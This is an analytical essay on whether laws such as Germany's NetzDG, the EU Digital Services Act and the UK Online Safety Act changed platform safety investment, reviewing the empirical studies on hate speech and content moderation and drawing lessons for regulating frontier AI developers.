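# Does legal compulsion change what technology firms invest in safety? Evidence from platform regulation and its bearing on frontier AI

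## The laws, the pledges and what counts as safety investment

Online platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and TikTok let almost anyone publish, and some of what people publish is illegal, including threats, incitement to hatred and images of child abuse. The companies use staff and software to find and remove these posts. European law has long exposed companies to liability for illegal material they know about and leave up. But until 2017, they mostly decided for themselves how to handle complaints, how many people to hire and what to publish about the outcome. Since then, Germany, the European Union and the United Kingdom have each made parts of this work a legal duty, with fines for companies that neglect it.

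Did those duties change how much the companies put into safety, or did they mostly require work the companies were already doing? The answer also matters for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because governments are now deciding how tightly to regulate them. Binding rules for those developers are too recent to have produced much evidence, but platform rules have produced nearly a decade of it. The German law took effect on a known date and left out smaller networks, so outsiders can compare services that had to comply with services that did not. It also forced the large networks to publish figures on complaints and staffing.

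The two industries have also begun to overlap. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission put ChatGPT under the strictest tier of the EU's platform law, a first for an AI chatbot, as Hajdari (2026) reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. Still, the lessons from platform regulation may not fully apply to AI, because a platform mostly polices what its users write, whereas an AI developer has to control what its own product does.

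### What to count

Safety investment means the money, staff and computing power a firm uses to reduce harm from its product, and the revenue it gives up to do so. It includes the pay of content moderators (employees or contractors who check posts against the law or the platform's rules), the servers that run hate-speech detection software, and the advertising income a company loses when it stops recommending popular but harmful videos. That lost income could be the largest item at some firms, but neither the German nor the EU law requires anyone to report it.

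Some of what a firm spends to obey a law is not safety investment. The largest platforms, for instance, pay the European Commission a yearly supervisory fee, which funds the regulator and does not make posts safer. Lawyers' work on a compliance filing is harder to classify, because it may or may not lead managers to a problem they would otherwise have missed. A company can also move people it already employed under a new legal heading. The law's effect on investment is the difference between what a firm spent and what it would have spent without the law, and nobody can observe the second amount.

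Researchers therefore measure inputs, actions and results instead. *Inputs* are what a company puts in, such as moderators and budgets. *Actions* are what it does with them, such as removing posts, answering complaints and publishing reports. *Results* are changes in harm, such as people seeing fewer illegal posts or fewer attacks on the people those posts target. Any of these can change without the others. Better software can raise removals while the number of moderators falls, and removals can also rise because users posted more illegal material.

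Germany's first round of company reports, covering early 2018, shows that an action count can be a poor measure of what it appears to track. *An Analysis of Germany's NetzDG Law* (Tworek and Leerssen, 2019) found that Facebook had received less than a hundredth as many complaints as YouTube or Twitter. Twitter counted 75,925 complaints of criminal insult, and Facebook counted 460. YouTube and Twitter had built the legal complaint into the ordinary "flag" link beside each post, while Facebook had put its form on a separate page several clicks away, for which the German authorities later fined it. Facebook's low count therefore does not show that it carried less illegal speech than the other two.

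Tworek and Leerssen also warn more generally that a count of removed posts does not show whether hate speech declined, because nobody knew how much illegal speech there was in total. It is also unclear how many of the removals resulted from the law. The companies checked each complaint against their own community guidelines first and applied German criminal law only if the post passed, and Google made most of its removals under the guidelines. Tworek and Leerssen suspect that the law's main effect may have been faster and more consistent enforcement of rules the companies had already written.

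### Germany's NetzDG

The Bundestag's *Act to Improve Enforcement of the Law in Social Networks* (2017) is better known as NetzDG, from its German name, *Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetz*. It applied to profit-making social networks with at least two million registered users in Germany and exempted journalistic sites and private messaging. It listed 22 offences from the existing criminal code, from incitement to hatred to insult, and created no new ones.

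The law added deadlines that ran from the receipt of a complaint. A network had to remove "manifestly unlawful" content within 24 hours and other unlawful content without delay, which generally meant within seven days. It could take longer than seven days if the legality of a post depended on disputed facts, and it could ask the author to respond. It could also refer a hard case to a recognised self-regulation body, provided it accepted that body's decision. The network had to tell both the complainant and the author what it had decided and why.

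A few provisions governed how companies handled complaints internally, though the Act did not specify how many people to hire. Managers had to check complaint handling every month and fix any organisational failing at once, and they had to offer complaints staff training and support in German at least every six months. Any network that received more than 100 complaints a year also had to publish a report every half-year. The report had to describe the staff who handled complaints and their language skills, and give the number of complaints, the number that led to removal and the time each removal took.

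NetzDG sets a maximum fine of €5 million for failures in complaint handling or reporting. Summaries usually give the maximum as €50 million because the general German law on regulatory offences allows it to rise tenfold, as ARTICLE 19 (2017), a free-speech organisation, explains. A company broke the law by running no effective complaints procedure, by publishing an incomplete report or by leaving an organisational fault uncorrected. The Future of Free Speech (2023), a research group, reads the takedown duty as punishable only when a company failed systematically, so one illegal post left online was not enough. If the Federal Office of Justice, which enforced the Act, wanted to base a fine on the illegality of a particular post, it first had to obtain a court ruling that the post was illegal. A company deciding whether to hire more moderators therefore had less to fear from any single mistake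 than from a badly run complaints procedure.

NetzDG entered into force on 1 October 2017 and gave networks three months to set up their procedures, so its deadlines became binding on 1 January 2018. A 2021 amendment let users ask a network to reconsider its decision. According to *Zur gesetzlichen Regulierung sozialer Medien*, by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), the EU's Digital Services Act applied in every member state from 17 February 2024 and displaced national rules on the same subject, and Germany repealed most of NetzDG.

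### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers many more companies than NetzDG did and sets them fewer deadlines. Under the final text from the Council of the EU, hosting services of any size must let people report illegal content electronically and must decide on those reports in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner", but they have no 24-hour deadline. A service that removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, must give the user a statement of reasons naming the law or house rule behind the decision. Online platforms also file these statements in a public EU database. All but the smallest platforms must offer a free internal appeal for at least six months after a decision, and users can also take a dispute to an out-of-court settlement body.

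The Act places its heaviest duties on very large online platforms and search engines, meaning services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The Commission designates them one by one, and each then has four months to comply. Once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect, the company must carry out a systemic risk assessment of the harms its own service may cause. The assessment must cover illegal content and effects on fundamental rights such as free expression, on elections and public security, and on gender-based violence, public health and the protection of children. The company must then reduce the risks it has found, and the Act lists more resources for moderation as one way to do so. The company also pays an outside auditor to give a yearly opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".

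The DSA goes somewhat further than the German law did in regulating inputs. A very large platform must have a compliance department that is independent of its operations and has "sufficient authority, stature and resources", and the company cannot remove the head of that department without the approval of its top management body. Management must also ensure adequate resources for managing risk, although the Act does not define "adequate". Every six months the company must publish how many people moderate content in each official EU language.

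The Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act, and up to 1% for supplying misleading information. It can add daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company complies. National authorities enforce the rules for smaller services. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* reports 28 designated services, the newest three of which have until January 2027 to comply.

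### The UK's Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act covers search engines and services on which users can encounter one another's content, if they have links to the UK. Small companies have no general exemption. The core duties, which the regulator Ofcom sets out in *Illegal content duties under the Online Safety Act*, are to assess the risk of illegal content on the service, put protections in place and keep records of both. A new service has three months to finish its assessment, and an existing one must reassess before any significant change. Services that children are likely to use have further duties. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's Online Safety Act* reports that existing providers had until 16 March 2025 to complete the first assessment, that Ofcom could penalise them from the following day, and that in severe cases it can ask a court to block a site in the UK.

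Schedule 13 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) caps the fine at £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For a small company the £18 million cap applies, and it could exceed the company's entire revenue. For a large company, the cap depends on which revenue qualifies. SCL's *Ofcom publishes approach for setting fees and maximum penalties* (2025) reports that Ofcom decided in 2025 to count global revenue only from the regulated parts of a service, so the calculation excludes a conglomerate's cloud or hardware business.

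The maximum fines under the three laws differ widely. For a company with €100 billion in worldwide turnover, the NetzDG maximum was €50 million for an offence, or 0.05% of turnover. The DSA maximum is €6 billion. The British maximum would be €10 billion if all the revenue qualified, and less if it did not. The fines regulators have actually imposed are far below these limits.

The British law has so far produced less public data than the other two. According to Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, in October 2026 Ofcom was still telling services in the Act's special categories to prepare for transparency reports and published summaries of their risk assessments.

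### Pledges, and pledges that turn into rules

All three laws are binding rules, meaning duties set by law and backed by a penalty. A voluntary pledge is a public commitment that no authority can fine a firm for breaking. The main European example is the 2016 Code of Conduct on hate speech, in which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube promised the European Commission that they would review most valid notices within 24 hours.

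The DSA has blurred this line. It encourages platforms to sign voluntary codes of conduct, but the yearly auditor must check whether a very large platform kept the commitments it made under them. A company under investigation can also offer commitments, which become binding if the Commission accepts them, with the 6% fine for a breach. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, describes this as in effect a settlement. A firm that keeps either kind of promise does so under a regulator's supervision, so its conduct is poor evidence of what pledges achieve on their own.

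### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Comparing a platform's behavior before and after a law is a nearly worthless test of the law's effect, because too much else happened in the same months. In March 2017 large advertisers pulled their money from YouTube after their ads ran beside extremist videos, which gave Google a commercial reason to act before the Bundestag had voted on the NetzDG. Germany held a federal election that September. In March 2018, less than three months after the NetzDG deadlines began to bind, the Cambridge Analytica scandal over harvested user data put Facebook under pressure worldwide. Software for detecting abusive posts also kept improving. A company that removed twice as many posts in 2018 as in 2016 might have done so for any of these reasons.

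Difference-in-differences is the standard way round the problem. The researcher measures the change in a group that a law covers, measures the change over the same period in a similar group that it does not cover, and subtracts:

effect of the law = (covered group after − covered group before) − (uncovered group after − uncovered group before)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of every 1,000 sampled German posts are hateful before NetzDG and 28 after it, a drop of 12. In Austria, where people use the same platforms in the same language but NetzDG did not apply, the figure falls from 40 to 33, a drop of 7. The scandals and the better software presumably affected both countries, so the Austrian drop is used as an estimate of their effect in Germany. Subtracting it gives an estimated effect of 5 for the law, compared with 12 from a before-and-after comparison of Germany alone.

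This comparison works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the law. Researchers check whether they did in the years before, which supports the assumption but cannot prove it. An election in only one of the countries could bias the estimate in either direction. Two other problems tend to shrink the estimate. If a company builds a German-language detection tool to meet the 24-hour deadline and also runs it in Austria, Austrian posts improve because of the German law, and subtracting the Austrian change removes part of the law's effect. If a company hired moderators in the autumn of 2017 in anticipation of the law, the "before" figure already includes part of that effect.

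The method also suits some of these laws better than others. NetzDG covered one country and exempted networks under two million users, so its effects can be compared with other countries and with smaller networks. The DSA applied across the EU, and services below its 45 million threshold differ from those above it in much more than their legal duties. The Online Safety Act exempts few services for being small, and the nearest foreign comparison, the EU, already had the DSA by the time Ofcom could issue fines. The best causal evidence is therefore likely to come from NetzDG, which is the oldest of the three laws and had the lowest maximum fine.

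Staffing is the hardest thing to compare before and after a law takes effect, because the NetzDG and DSA figures start only once the law requires them. The NetzDG reports, which include staffing details, begin with the first half of 2018, and the DSA's counts of moderators by language begin only after a platform is designated.

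## Four views of what makes firms spend on safety

Few staffing figures are available from before the laws, so people arguing about the laws' effects have relied heavily on reasoning about incentives. Former platform employees, campaigners and researchers offer four main explanations of why a firm spends what it does on safety, and several of them accept parts of more than one.

### Other people bear the harm

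Jonathan Bellack's *My First Guest Post* explains how safety teams at very rich companies lose budget contests. Bellack spent fifteen years at Google as a product manager in advertising and counter-abuse, and wrote the essay after reports that a tenth of Meta's revenue came from scams and other illegal content.

At a company of that size, he writes, money is effectively infinite and everyone knows it, so every team asks for more. He cannot remember any Google team coming to a planning meeting without asking to grow and arguing that the need was urgent. Executives still have to choose, because granting everything would encourage silly requests, and new staff and data centers take time to add. No executive can follow the details of every specialist's case, so they make teams translate their requests into comparable numbers, often using "objectives and key results" (OKRs), a system of measurable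 targets.

Safety teams have a harder time justifying their budgets than other teams do. A team with customers can promise revenue, and an experimental team can promise a new market. Lawyers and security staff can point to companies that were harmed by ignoring a risk. But nobody has defined how little fraud or harassment would be "safe enough", and to an executive a safety team's warnings sound like everyone else's. Elon Musk's cuts at X, formerly Twitter, made safety spending even harder to justify. Musk dismissed 30–50% of the staff who enforced the platform's rules, and usage shrank but the service survived. Bellack thinks this suggests that there is "a viable minimum spend".

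Bellack thinks this way of deciding makes sense inside the company and is "a huge bet on externalities", meaning costs that fall on people outside it. He compares it to General Electric and General Motors dumping chemicals and paint into the Hudson River, and says water pollution began to fall only after the Clean Water Act of 1972 required permits and waste treatment. He admits the analogy is imperfect, since human behavior can't be purified like wastewater, but concludes that government intervention "may be required". He thinks platforms respond to bad press because executives fear that criticism will grow into a public demand for regulation. If he is right, some of the spending that looks voluntary also depends on the prospect of a law.

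Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, reach a similar conclusion from data. They sampled tweets from a single day in September 2022, found most of the hateful ones still online five months later, and estimated that Twitter could have prevented most exposure to them at an affordable cost by letting software rank posts for human reviewers. They therefore attribute the failure to how platforms allocate resources rather than to inadequate technology. Platforms have reason to hire too few reviewers because reviewers cost money and would remove divisive posts that often keep users engaged. On this view, regulation has to make platforms pay for the harm because they do not curb hate speech adequately on their own.

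The same argument appears in debates about AI. Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, wants legal liability and regulation because he says competition drives developers to unsafe decisions "whose costs are borne by the American people" (quoted in Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point out that the leading AI startups could in theory slow down at any time, but they are racing each other. The slowdown plans that executives floated in September 2026 therefore depend on companies acting together and, to some extent, on government regulation.

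Two findings would count against this explanation. The first is that a firm raised its safety spending, and kept it up through a bad year, where no law was in force or expected. The second is that, after a binding rule was introduced and properly enforced, the firms it covered spent no more on safety than similar firms it did not cover.

### The law moves effort to the wrong place

Free-expression groups agree that firms respond to penalties, but object to the behaviour the penalties encourage. Under NetzDG, a network risked a fine for repeatedly leaving unlawful posts online but not for deleting lawful ones. A moderator with a doubtful post and a 24-hour deadline would therefore tend to delete it. Human Rights Watch, in *Germany* (2018), warned that the law "turns private companies into overzealous censors to avoid steep fines", and noted that even courts can struggle with such cases. The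 Future of Free Speech's *The Digital Berlin Wall* (2020) records the same criticism, that the law encouraged companies to "err on the side of caution".

Before the Act took effect, ARTICLE 19 called for its repeal and identified provisions that strengthened this incentive. The Act did not define how many wrong decisions would amount to a systematic failure, so a cautious company would aim for none. It did not protect a company that left a post up in good faith, and it gave authors no way to challenge wrongful deletions. ARTICLE 19 also criticized the official explanation of an earlier draft, which told companies to check only the outward elements of an offense and ignore the author's intent and any legal defense. A company following it could delete a post whose author a court would acquit.

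The complaint is also about staff time. In *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform*, Keller (2024), a former Google lawyer who now works on platform regulation at Stanford, describes content moderation turning into a "compliance function" like anti-bribery or tax work. To stay out of trouble, corporate compliance teams often do somewhat more than a law requires. Keller thinks the public may benefit when companies do this with privacy law. But doing more than a speech law requires means silencing lawful speech.

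Platforms must log each decision in categories that regulators have chosen. One auditor told Keller he would ask what process had produced a rule, not whether the rule was right. A moderator at a smaller platform said her team now spent too much time on work "that is not keeping anybody safe". Some safety staff told her they expected regulators to focus on how long a company takes to resolve a complaint, because it is easy to measure. Keller warns that such time targets distort moderators' choices, for example by favoring rules they can enforce with a single click. She still considers much of the change justified, because outsiders need standard records to check what the companies do.

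Heldt (2019), in *Reading between the lines and the numbers*, criticises the half-yearly reports that NetzDG required. They were supposed to let the public and the German parliament judge the law, but Heldt found them useless for that purpose because of the same differences between complaint forms that Tworek and Leerssen described. Facebook's form also warned users that a false statement could be punishable, which might deter people with genuine complaints. Heldt suggests that networks checked posts against their own guidelines first because a guideline removal takes a post down worldwide, while a removal under German law only blocks it in Germany, and because applying criminal law takes more skilled and more expensive review. But she writes that the takedown figures did not support the fear of mass deletion, and that the law brought larger and more specialised reviewer teams.

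*EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act*, a report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, makes a similar complaint about the DSA. Many platforms give "scope of platform service" as the category for a removal, so outsiders learn little about which rule or law the post broke. ITIF would keep these removal reports but make them more precise. It objects more to laws that prescribe how platforms moderate, because of their effect on free speech, and it warns that a company facing many national laws may apply the strictest one everywhere for simplicity.

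Rachel Griffin, a legal scholar, thinks NetzDG targeted the wrong part of the business. Her *New School Speech Regulation and Online Hate Speech* cites a leaked internal Facebook study from 2016, which found that over a third of Germany's large political groups promoted hate speech and that Facebook's recommendations had prompted 64% of the people who joined such groups. NetzDG sped up deletion after user complaints but did not address recommendations. A company could therefore comply fully without losing any revenue from promoting these groups.

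This explanation would be hard to defend if covered platforms removed more illegal posts without removing more lawful ones, and hired new people to do it. The Counter Extremism Project, in *Germany's NetzDG*, says part of this has already happened, concluding from the low removal rates for reported posts that the law had not forced platforms to "take down, ask later".

### Business interest does most of the work

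*Helping People Have Safe Experiences Is Best for Our Business* (2021), by Meta's vice president of content policy, Monika Bickert, argues that removing harmful posts is good for revenue because users do not want to see them and advertisers do not want to appear next to them. Bickert was replying to the charge that Meta put profit before safety, in a week when members of the European Parliament were to hear about that charge and leaked internal documents. She says Meta was on track to spend more than $5 billion on safety and security that year and had almost halved the hate speech people saw on Facebook in three quarters. The DSA was not yet law, though NetzDG already applied in Germany. Bickert welcomed the DSA as a way to set standards that every company should meet.

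The advertisers who left YouTube in March 2017 illustrate the pressure she describes. Economic theory also offers some support. In the model in *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (2021), a platform that cares only about profit still moderates, and how it moderates depends on whether it earns money from advertising or subscriptions. Whether such a platform has any reason to perfect its moderation technology is a separate question in the model, and Tonneau and colleagues would say that firms spend too little on this.

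A company can also make its own promises harder to break. Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body, reviews some of the company's content decisions. *Actually Existing Platform Self-Constraint* argues that executives suffer less political damage for following their own rules when they can blame the Board for an unpopular decision, which makes their promise to follow those rules more credible.

Supporters also claim that voluntary measures can adapt faster than law. Even ARTICLE 19, a critic of the platforms' power, argued in 2017 that fixed takedown procedures could inhibit newer ideas, such as letting a user who objects to a post start a conversation with its author. The claim is much more prominent in AI, because the technology changes faster than a legislature can act. Duball reports that US House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological advances had helped to make an earlier House task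 force's proposals for AI "obsolete". Duball also covers the alternative that the White House chose in September 2026, a joint safety commitment that six companies signed and no authority enforces. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the developers' "self-policing". Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". ABC News' *AI founders cheer Trump's calls for the industry to police itself* (2026) reports that investors and founders at a San Francisco event welcomed the hands-off approach.

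Some AI developers have moved away from this view. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 OpenAI wanted "voluntary partnership" with the federal government and protection from "overly burdensome state laws". Silicon UK's *OpenAI Argues Case For AI-Friendly US Rules* adds that companies would take part on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" and could receive legal protection in return, including exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models.

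*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the positions of five developers. By November 2026, OpenAI wanted every state law to require a public safety framework, independent audits and incident reporting. Anthropic wanted an agency that could block a dangerous model's release, and Microsoft had called for licenses. Google preferred that developers certify themselves to a new industry-funded body under government supervision. Meta came closest to the voluntary view. It rejected review before release, arguing that a delay of even a month could cause the United States to lose its lead, and offered instead to give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training.

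On this view, a company's safety effort should depend on what users and advertisers want, and little on which country they are in. The view would be weaker if a company did markedly more in a country with a binding rule than in a similar market without one, or if companies dropped their pledges once the threat of a law receded, even though users and advertisers still wanted the same things.

### Enforcement, owners and politics matter more than the text

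Echikson and Ibsen (2018), writing about NetzDG almost eleven months after its deadlines took effect, argued that the will to fight online hate is not enough and that the tools must work as well as possible. Those who stress enforcement make the same point about the law, which must also work in practice. They think a company treats a statute like any other business risk, considering how likely a fine is, how large it would be, and whether the government will still want to collect it in two years.

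Tonneau and colleagues hold this view alongside the first one. They think the maximum fines in the German and British laws are already high enough to make moderation the rational choice, but that "a penalty shapes incentives only if it is enforced". Although German law required the removal of the hateful posts in their sample, they found that German posts were removed no more often than posts in languages without such a rule. They suggest NetzDG's fines as a possible reason, since these punished failures of reporting and procedure, not failures to remove posts.

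The size of a moderation budget also depends on who sets it. Musk's cuts at X are the obvious example, and Tonneau and colleagues describe a wider move to replace human reviewers with AI to save money, often in the name of free expression. But they attribute most of the weak enforcement they found to the team in place before Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, which happened during the five months they studied.

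Politicians also affect the odds of enforcement. Human Rights Watch reported that four of Germany's larger parties opposed NetzDG within weeks of its deadlines becoming binding. ITIF notes that in February 2025 President Trump named the DSA among the foreign measures his administration would scrutinise. Politicians can also press firms to do more without formal enforcement. Keller cites the public letters in which Thierry Breton, then an EU commissioner, told platforms to change how they moderated. For frontier AI, Huamani and Chan list competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and Trump's resistance as the obstacles to a slowdown. At the time, both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public.

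A law that changed behavior before anyone had paid a fine would be evidence against this view. Human Rights Watch saw signs of that in February 2018, when companies had already hired reviewers and built new complaint forms before the German government had published its scale of fines. It would be stronger evidence if an owner who disliked moderation cut it everywhere except where a law required it.

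### Where the four views disagree

The views make different predictions on six points.

1. *Illegal content.* If firms neglect harm because others bear it, a binding rule should reduce illegal posts on the platforms it covers. Griffin expects little change while recommendations stay as they are. Those who credit business interest expect covered and uncovered services to improve together, and those who stress enforcement expect a gain only where regulators punish companies for leaving posts up.

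2. *Lawful speech.* Free-expression groups predict that covered platforms will delete more lawful posts. Tonneau and colleagues believe that paying for more human review would reduce both kinds of mistake, so that a law which raised budgets could protect lawful speech too.

3. *Staff and budgets.* Bellack's account implies that a legal duty would give safety teams the argument they lack in budget meetings. Keller expects the duty to move existing staff from judging posts to documenting decisions. Bickert's reasoning ties spending to what users and advertisers will tolerate, and the enforcement view ties it to the owner's wish to cut costs.

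4. *Fines against costs.* Tonneau and colleagues compare the cost of moderation with the maximum fine, while the enforcement view looks at the fine a company can realistically expect. For the free-expression groups even a small expected fine may be enough to cause damage, because deleting a doubtful post costs a company almost nothing.

5. *Reports and audits.* ITIF thinks better-designed reports would make moderation fairer, and Heldt wants clearer rules about what they must contain. Keller warns that the work of producing them can crowd out the work they describe.

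6. *Pledges without a law.* Bickert's argument implies that a pledge will last as long as it serves the business. Bellack's implies that it will last as long as executives fear regulation, and the enforcement view would add that a new owner or a new government can end it overnight.

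## Whether illegal content fell after the laws took effect

Two teams of economists found that right-wing Twitter users wrote somewhat less hateful tweets after NetzDG took effect. But a 2022 audit of Twitter found four out of five hateful posts still online after five months, and in tests under the DSA, the largest platforms left up about half of the illegal posts that a German non-profit had reported to them. Much of the apparent conflict arises because the economists measured how hateful users' tweets were, while the later studies measured how many posts stayed online.

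### German tweets against Austrian ones

Andres and Slivko (2021), in *Combating Online Hate Speech*, compared followers of two right-wing populist parties, Alternative for Germany (AfD) and the Freedom Party of Austria (FPÖ). In May 2020 they randomly sampled 5,500 Twitter followers of each party and read the profiles by hand to work out where people lived. That left 1,337 users who had posted on the relevant subjects, 602 in Germany and 735 elsewhere, mostly in Austria. These users posted 2.3 million tweets between July 2016 and June 2019. The analysis focuses on the 160,000 containing word stems related to migration, religion or terrorism.

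The study scored the tweets with Perspective, a Google tool that rates text from 0 to 1 on several scales. "Toxicity" is roughly how likely a comment is to drive people out of a discussion, and "identity attack" is hostility to someone because of who they are. After January 2018, German scores fell relative to the comparison group by about 2 percentage points for toxicity, severe toxicity and insult, and by 3 points for identity attacks. Most of these changes were 6–10% of a standard deviation, the usual spread between tweets, and too small to notice while scrolling through a timeline.

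Scores for threats did not change measurably. Andres and Slivko suggest this is because threats were already illegal, but that explanation is weak because everything else on NetzDG's list was already illegal too.

They also counted tweets that scored above 0.5. Among the 492 users who had posted at least twice before the law and at least twice after it, the number of hateful tweets fell by 8–11%, depending on the scale. The fall in threats was not statistically significant, and several of the other falls were only barely significant. Identity attacks, the most common kind, fell by about one tweet per user per month.

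The design is fairly sound. German and comparison scores moved together before the law, and the effect disappeared when the law's start date was set to January 2017. There was also no measurable effect across all 2.3 million tweets, as one would expect of a law aimed at incitement and insult. But the comparison depends heavily on what happened in Austria. Raw average toxicity fell from 0.45 to 0.42 in the German group and rose from 0.40 to 0.43 in the comparison group. Statistical controls reduce the difference between these changes from 0.06 to 0.02, but anything that made Austrian right-wing users angrier in 2018, and had no German counterpart, would still make the German law look effective.

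The estimate could also be too low. The most hateful Austrian users toned down their language too in the last three quarters of the period, perhaps because they were reading and answering milder German tweets.

The largest gap in the data is that Andres and Slivko could only see tweets still online in May 2020, so they could not distinguish tweets Twitter had deleted from tweets nobody had written. They think users changed their behavior more than Twitter did, because the German scores shifted in the middle of the range while the number of extremely hateful tweets barely moved, and moderators would be expected to remove mainly the extreme tweets. German users did not leave in unusual numbers either. After the law, 20% of them dropped out of the sample, compared with 24% of Austrian users.

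Hateful tweets received 3–8% more retweets than other tweets, and NetzDG had no measurable effect on that gap. This result bears on Griffin's objection that the law ignored how platforms spread posts.

### Refugee tweets and attacks on refugees

Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, studied users within German-language Twitter. They collected all 811,332 surviving tweets from 2016 to 2019 that contained the word *Flüchtling* (refugee) and scored their toxicity with Perspective. They then compared users whom the law should have affected strongly with everyone else. In one comparison, the strongly affected group was the quarter of users whose refugee tweets had been most toxic before the law. In the other, it was followers of the AfD.

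Toxicity fell by 19% among the most toxic users and by 5% among AfD followers. The first drop is about the difference between a tweet demanding that "refugee scum" be thrown out of Germany and one demanding that "these refugees" get out.

The 19% is probably too high. The economists chose that group by how toxic its tweets had been before the law. Some of those people had been going through an angry spell, or had posted a handful of refugee tweets that happened to be nasty, so they would look milder afterwards even if nothing had changed. This regression to the mean would produce a drop exactly when the selection period ends. Selecting people who follow the AfD doesn't create this bias, so the 5% is more reliable. It is also close to the Austrian comparison, where 2 points on an average of 0.43 is about 5%.

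Jiménez Durán and colleagues date the law from October 2017, three months before its deadlines became binding and only days after the federal election, so its effect is a little hard to separate from that of the campaign ending. The effect among AfD followers was also fragile. It disappeared in early 2019, when a refugee was on trial for the rape and murder of a 14-year-old girl and the AfD was campaigning on the case.

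The same team found that users did not leave the regulated platforms. Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube gained about 8% more users in Germany than one would expect from their growth in 35 other rich countries and from the German traffic of three unregulated sites, Amazon, Netflix and Wikipedia. This fits Bickert's claim that moderation is good for business, although those three sites are not close competitors of Twitter.

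Their most striking claim is about violence. They tested whether attacks on refugees fell more in towns where more people had been reading hateful posts. Nobody records what a town reads, so they used activity on the AfD's Facebook page, the main gathering place for anti-refugee content, as a proxy. They could place 34,389 of the people who had interacted with the page by October 2017 in a particular town, and they divided each town's number by its population. The average was about 3 per 10,000 inhabitants. This exposure measure shows how many active AfD supporters a town had on Facebook, not how many hateful posts anyone there saw.

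The study compared towns' exposure with 10,080 anti-refugee incidents in 4,466 municipalities from 2016 to 2019, mostly damage to refugee housing, with about 1,700 assaults. After the law, a town one standard deviation above the average in exposure had about 1% fewer incidents per quarter than a town at the average. This is a difference between towns, not an estimate of how many attacks the law prevented across Germany. The percentage is also approximate, because more than half of the municipalities recorded no incidents in the four years, and the transformation the study used to handle the zeros does not convert neatly into percentages.

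Several checks support the finding. Attacks followed the same trend in exposed and unexposed towns before the law. Towns where many people *voted* for the AfD saw relatively more attacks afterwards, so the drop does not simply reflect calmer politics in right-wing places. The effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one, which suggests that the law made it harder to organise attacks online. However, the team could establish the number of attackers in only 9% of cases. Surveys of the same people in 2016 and 2018 found that social media users had not become warmer towards refugees.

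To estimate a national figure, they built a "synthetic Germany", a weighted mix of 21 other countries whose combined hate-crime rate had tracked Germany's before 2017. Real Germany then had about 250 fewer violent hate crimes a year than the synthetic one. More than half of the weight fell on Lithuania, which is an unlikely match for Germany, but the result held without it. A similar exercise for homicides, which the law should not have affected, showed no effect.

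### Most hateful tweets stayed up in 2022

None of this shows that Twitter removed more. Tonneau and colleagues could examine removal directly because they started from tweets that other researchers had collected ten minutes after posting, before most deletions. The collection holds all 375 million public tweets and retweets from one day in September 2022. Tonneau's team sampled 540,000 original tweets across eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and three native speakers labelled each one under Twitter's policy on hateful conduct. About 0.29% were hateful. Five months later, the team checked which tweets still existed.

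In the random samples by language, 144 of 706 hateful tweets (20.4%) had disappeared. This overstates how many Twitter removed, since the data do not distinguish its deletions from those by the tweets' authors. Account suspensions, which only Twitter can impose, accounted for 8.6%. Hateful tweets were barely more likely to disappear than ordinary ones, while scams were 29 percentage points more likely and adult content 17 points more likely. Explicit calls for violence stayed up as often as milder hate. An earlier estimate for English tweets in 2020 put removal after one month at 3.6%, so moderation was probably not unusually lax on the day studied.

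For German, the count was 12 of 74 (16.2%), compared with 20.9% for the other seven languages combined. This comparison is the evidence that NetzDG did not raise removals, but it is weaker than it appears.

- With 74 tweets, the true German rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 10% to 26%. By Tonneau and colleagues' own calculation, their comparisons between languages could reliably detect only gaps of 18–26 points.
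- The annotators applied Twitter's policy, not the German criminal code. Some tweets that broke the policy were legal in Germany.
- NetzDG's duty to act began with a complaint. Two-thirds of the hateful tweets had drawn no likes, replies or shares in their first ten minutes, and many may never have met anyone inclined to report them.
- A tweet that Twitter blocked only in Germany, for breaking German law but not its own rules, would probably still have counted as online.

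The audit also raises a doubt about the two earlier studies. Perspective was the best tool Tonneau and colleagues could find for German, and it still confused hate with general rudeness. Its average precision, a score on which 1 means that every hateful tweet ranks above every other tweet, was 0.12. Some of the fall in Perspective scores after NetzDG may therefore reflect less swearing and abuse that no law prohibited. The fall still shows that people wrote differently, but it is weaker evidence about illegal content.

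### What it would have cost to do better

The same weakness led Tonneau and colleagues to ask what software and people could do together. Software that cannot decide whether a tweet is hateful can still put likely candidates near the top of a list: half of all hateful tweets ranked in the top 3.2%. In their simulation, software ranks the day's tweets by likely hatefulness and early engagement, and moderators read down from the top until their time runs out:

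tweets reviewed per day = moderators × tweets per hour × hours per day ÷ reviewers per tweet

They assumed that each moderator reviews 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day and that three moderators review every tweet, so 100 moderators would get through about 26,700 tweets a day. They took staffing numbers from the first figures X published under the DSA, for August to October 2023, and assumed that 31% of moderators' work concerned hate speech.

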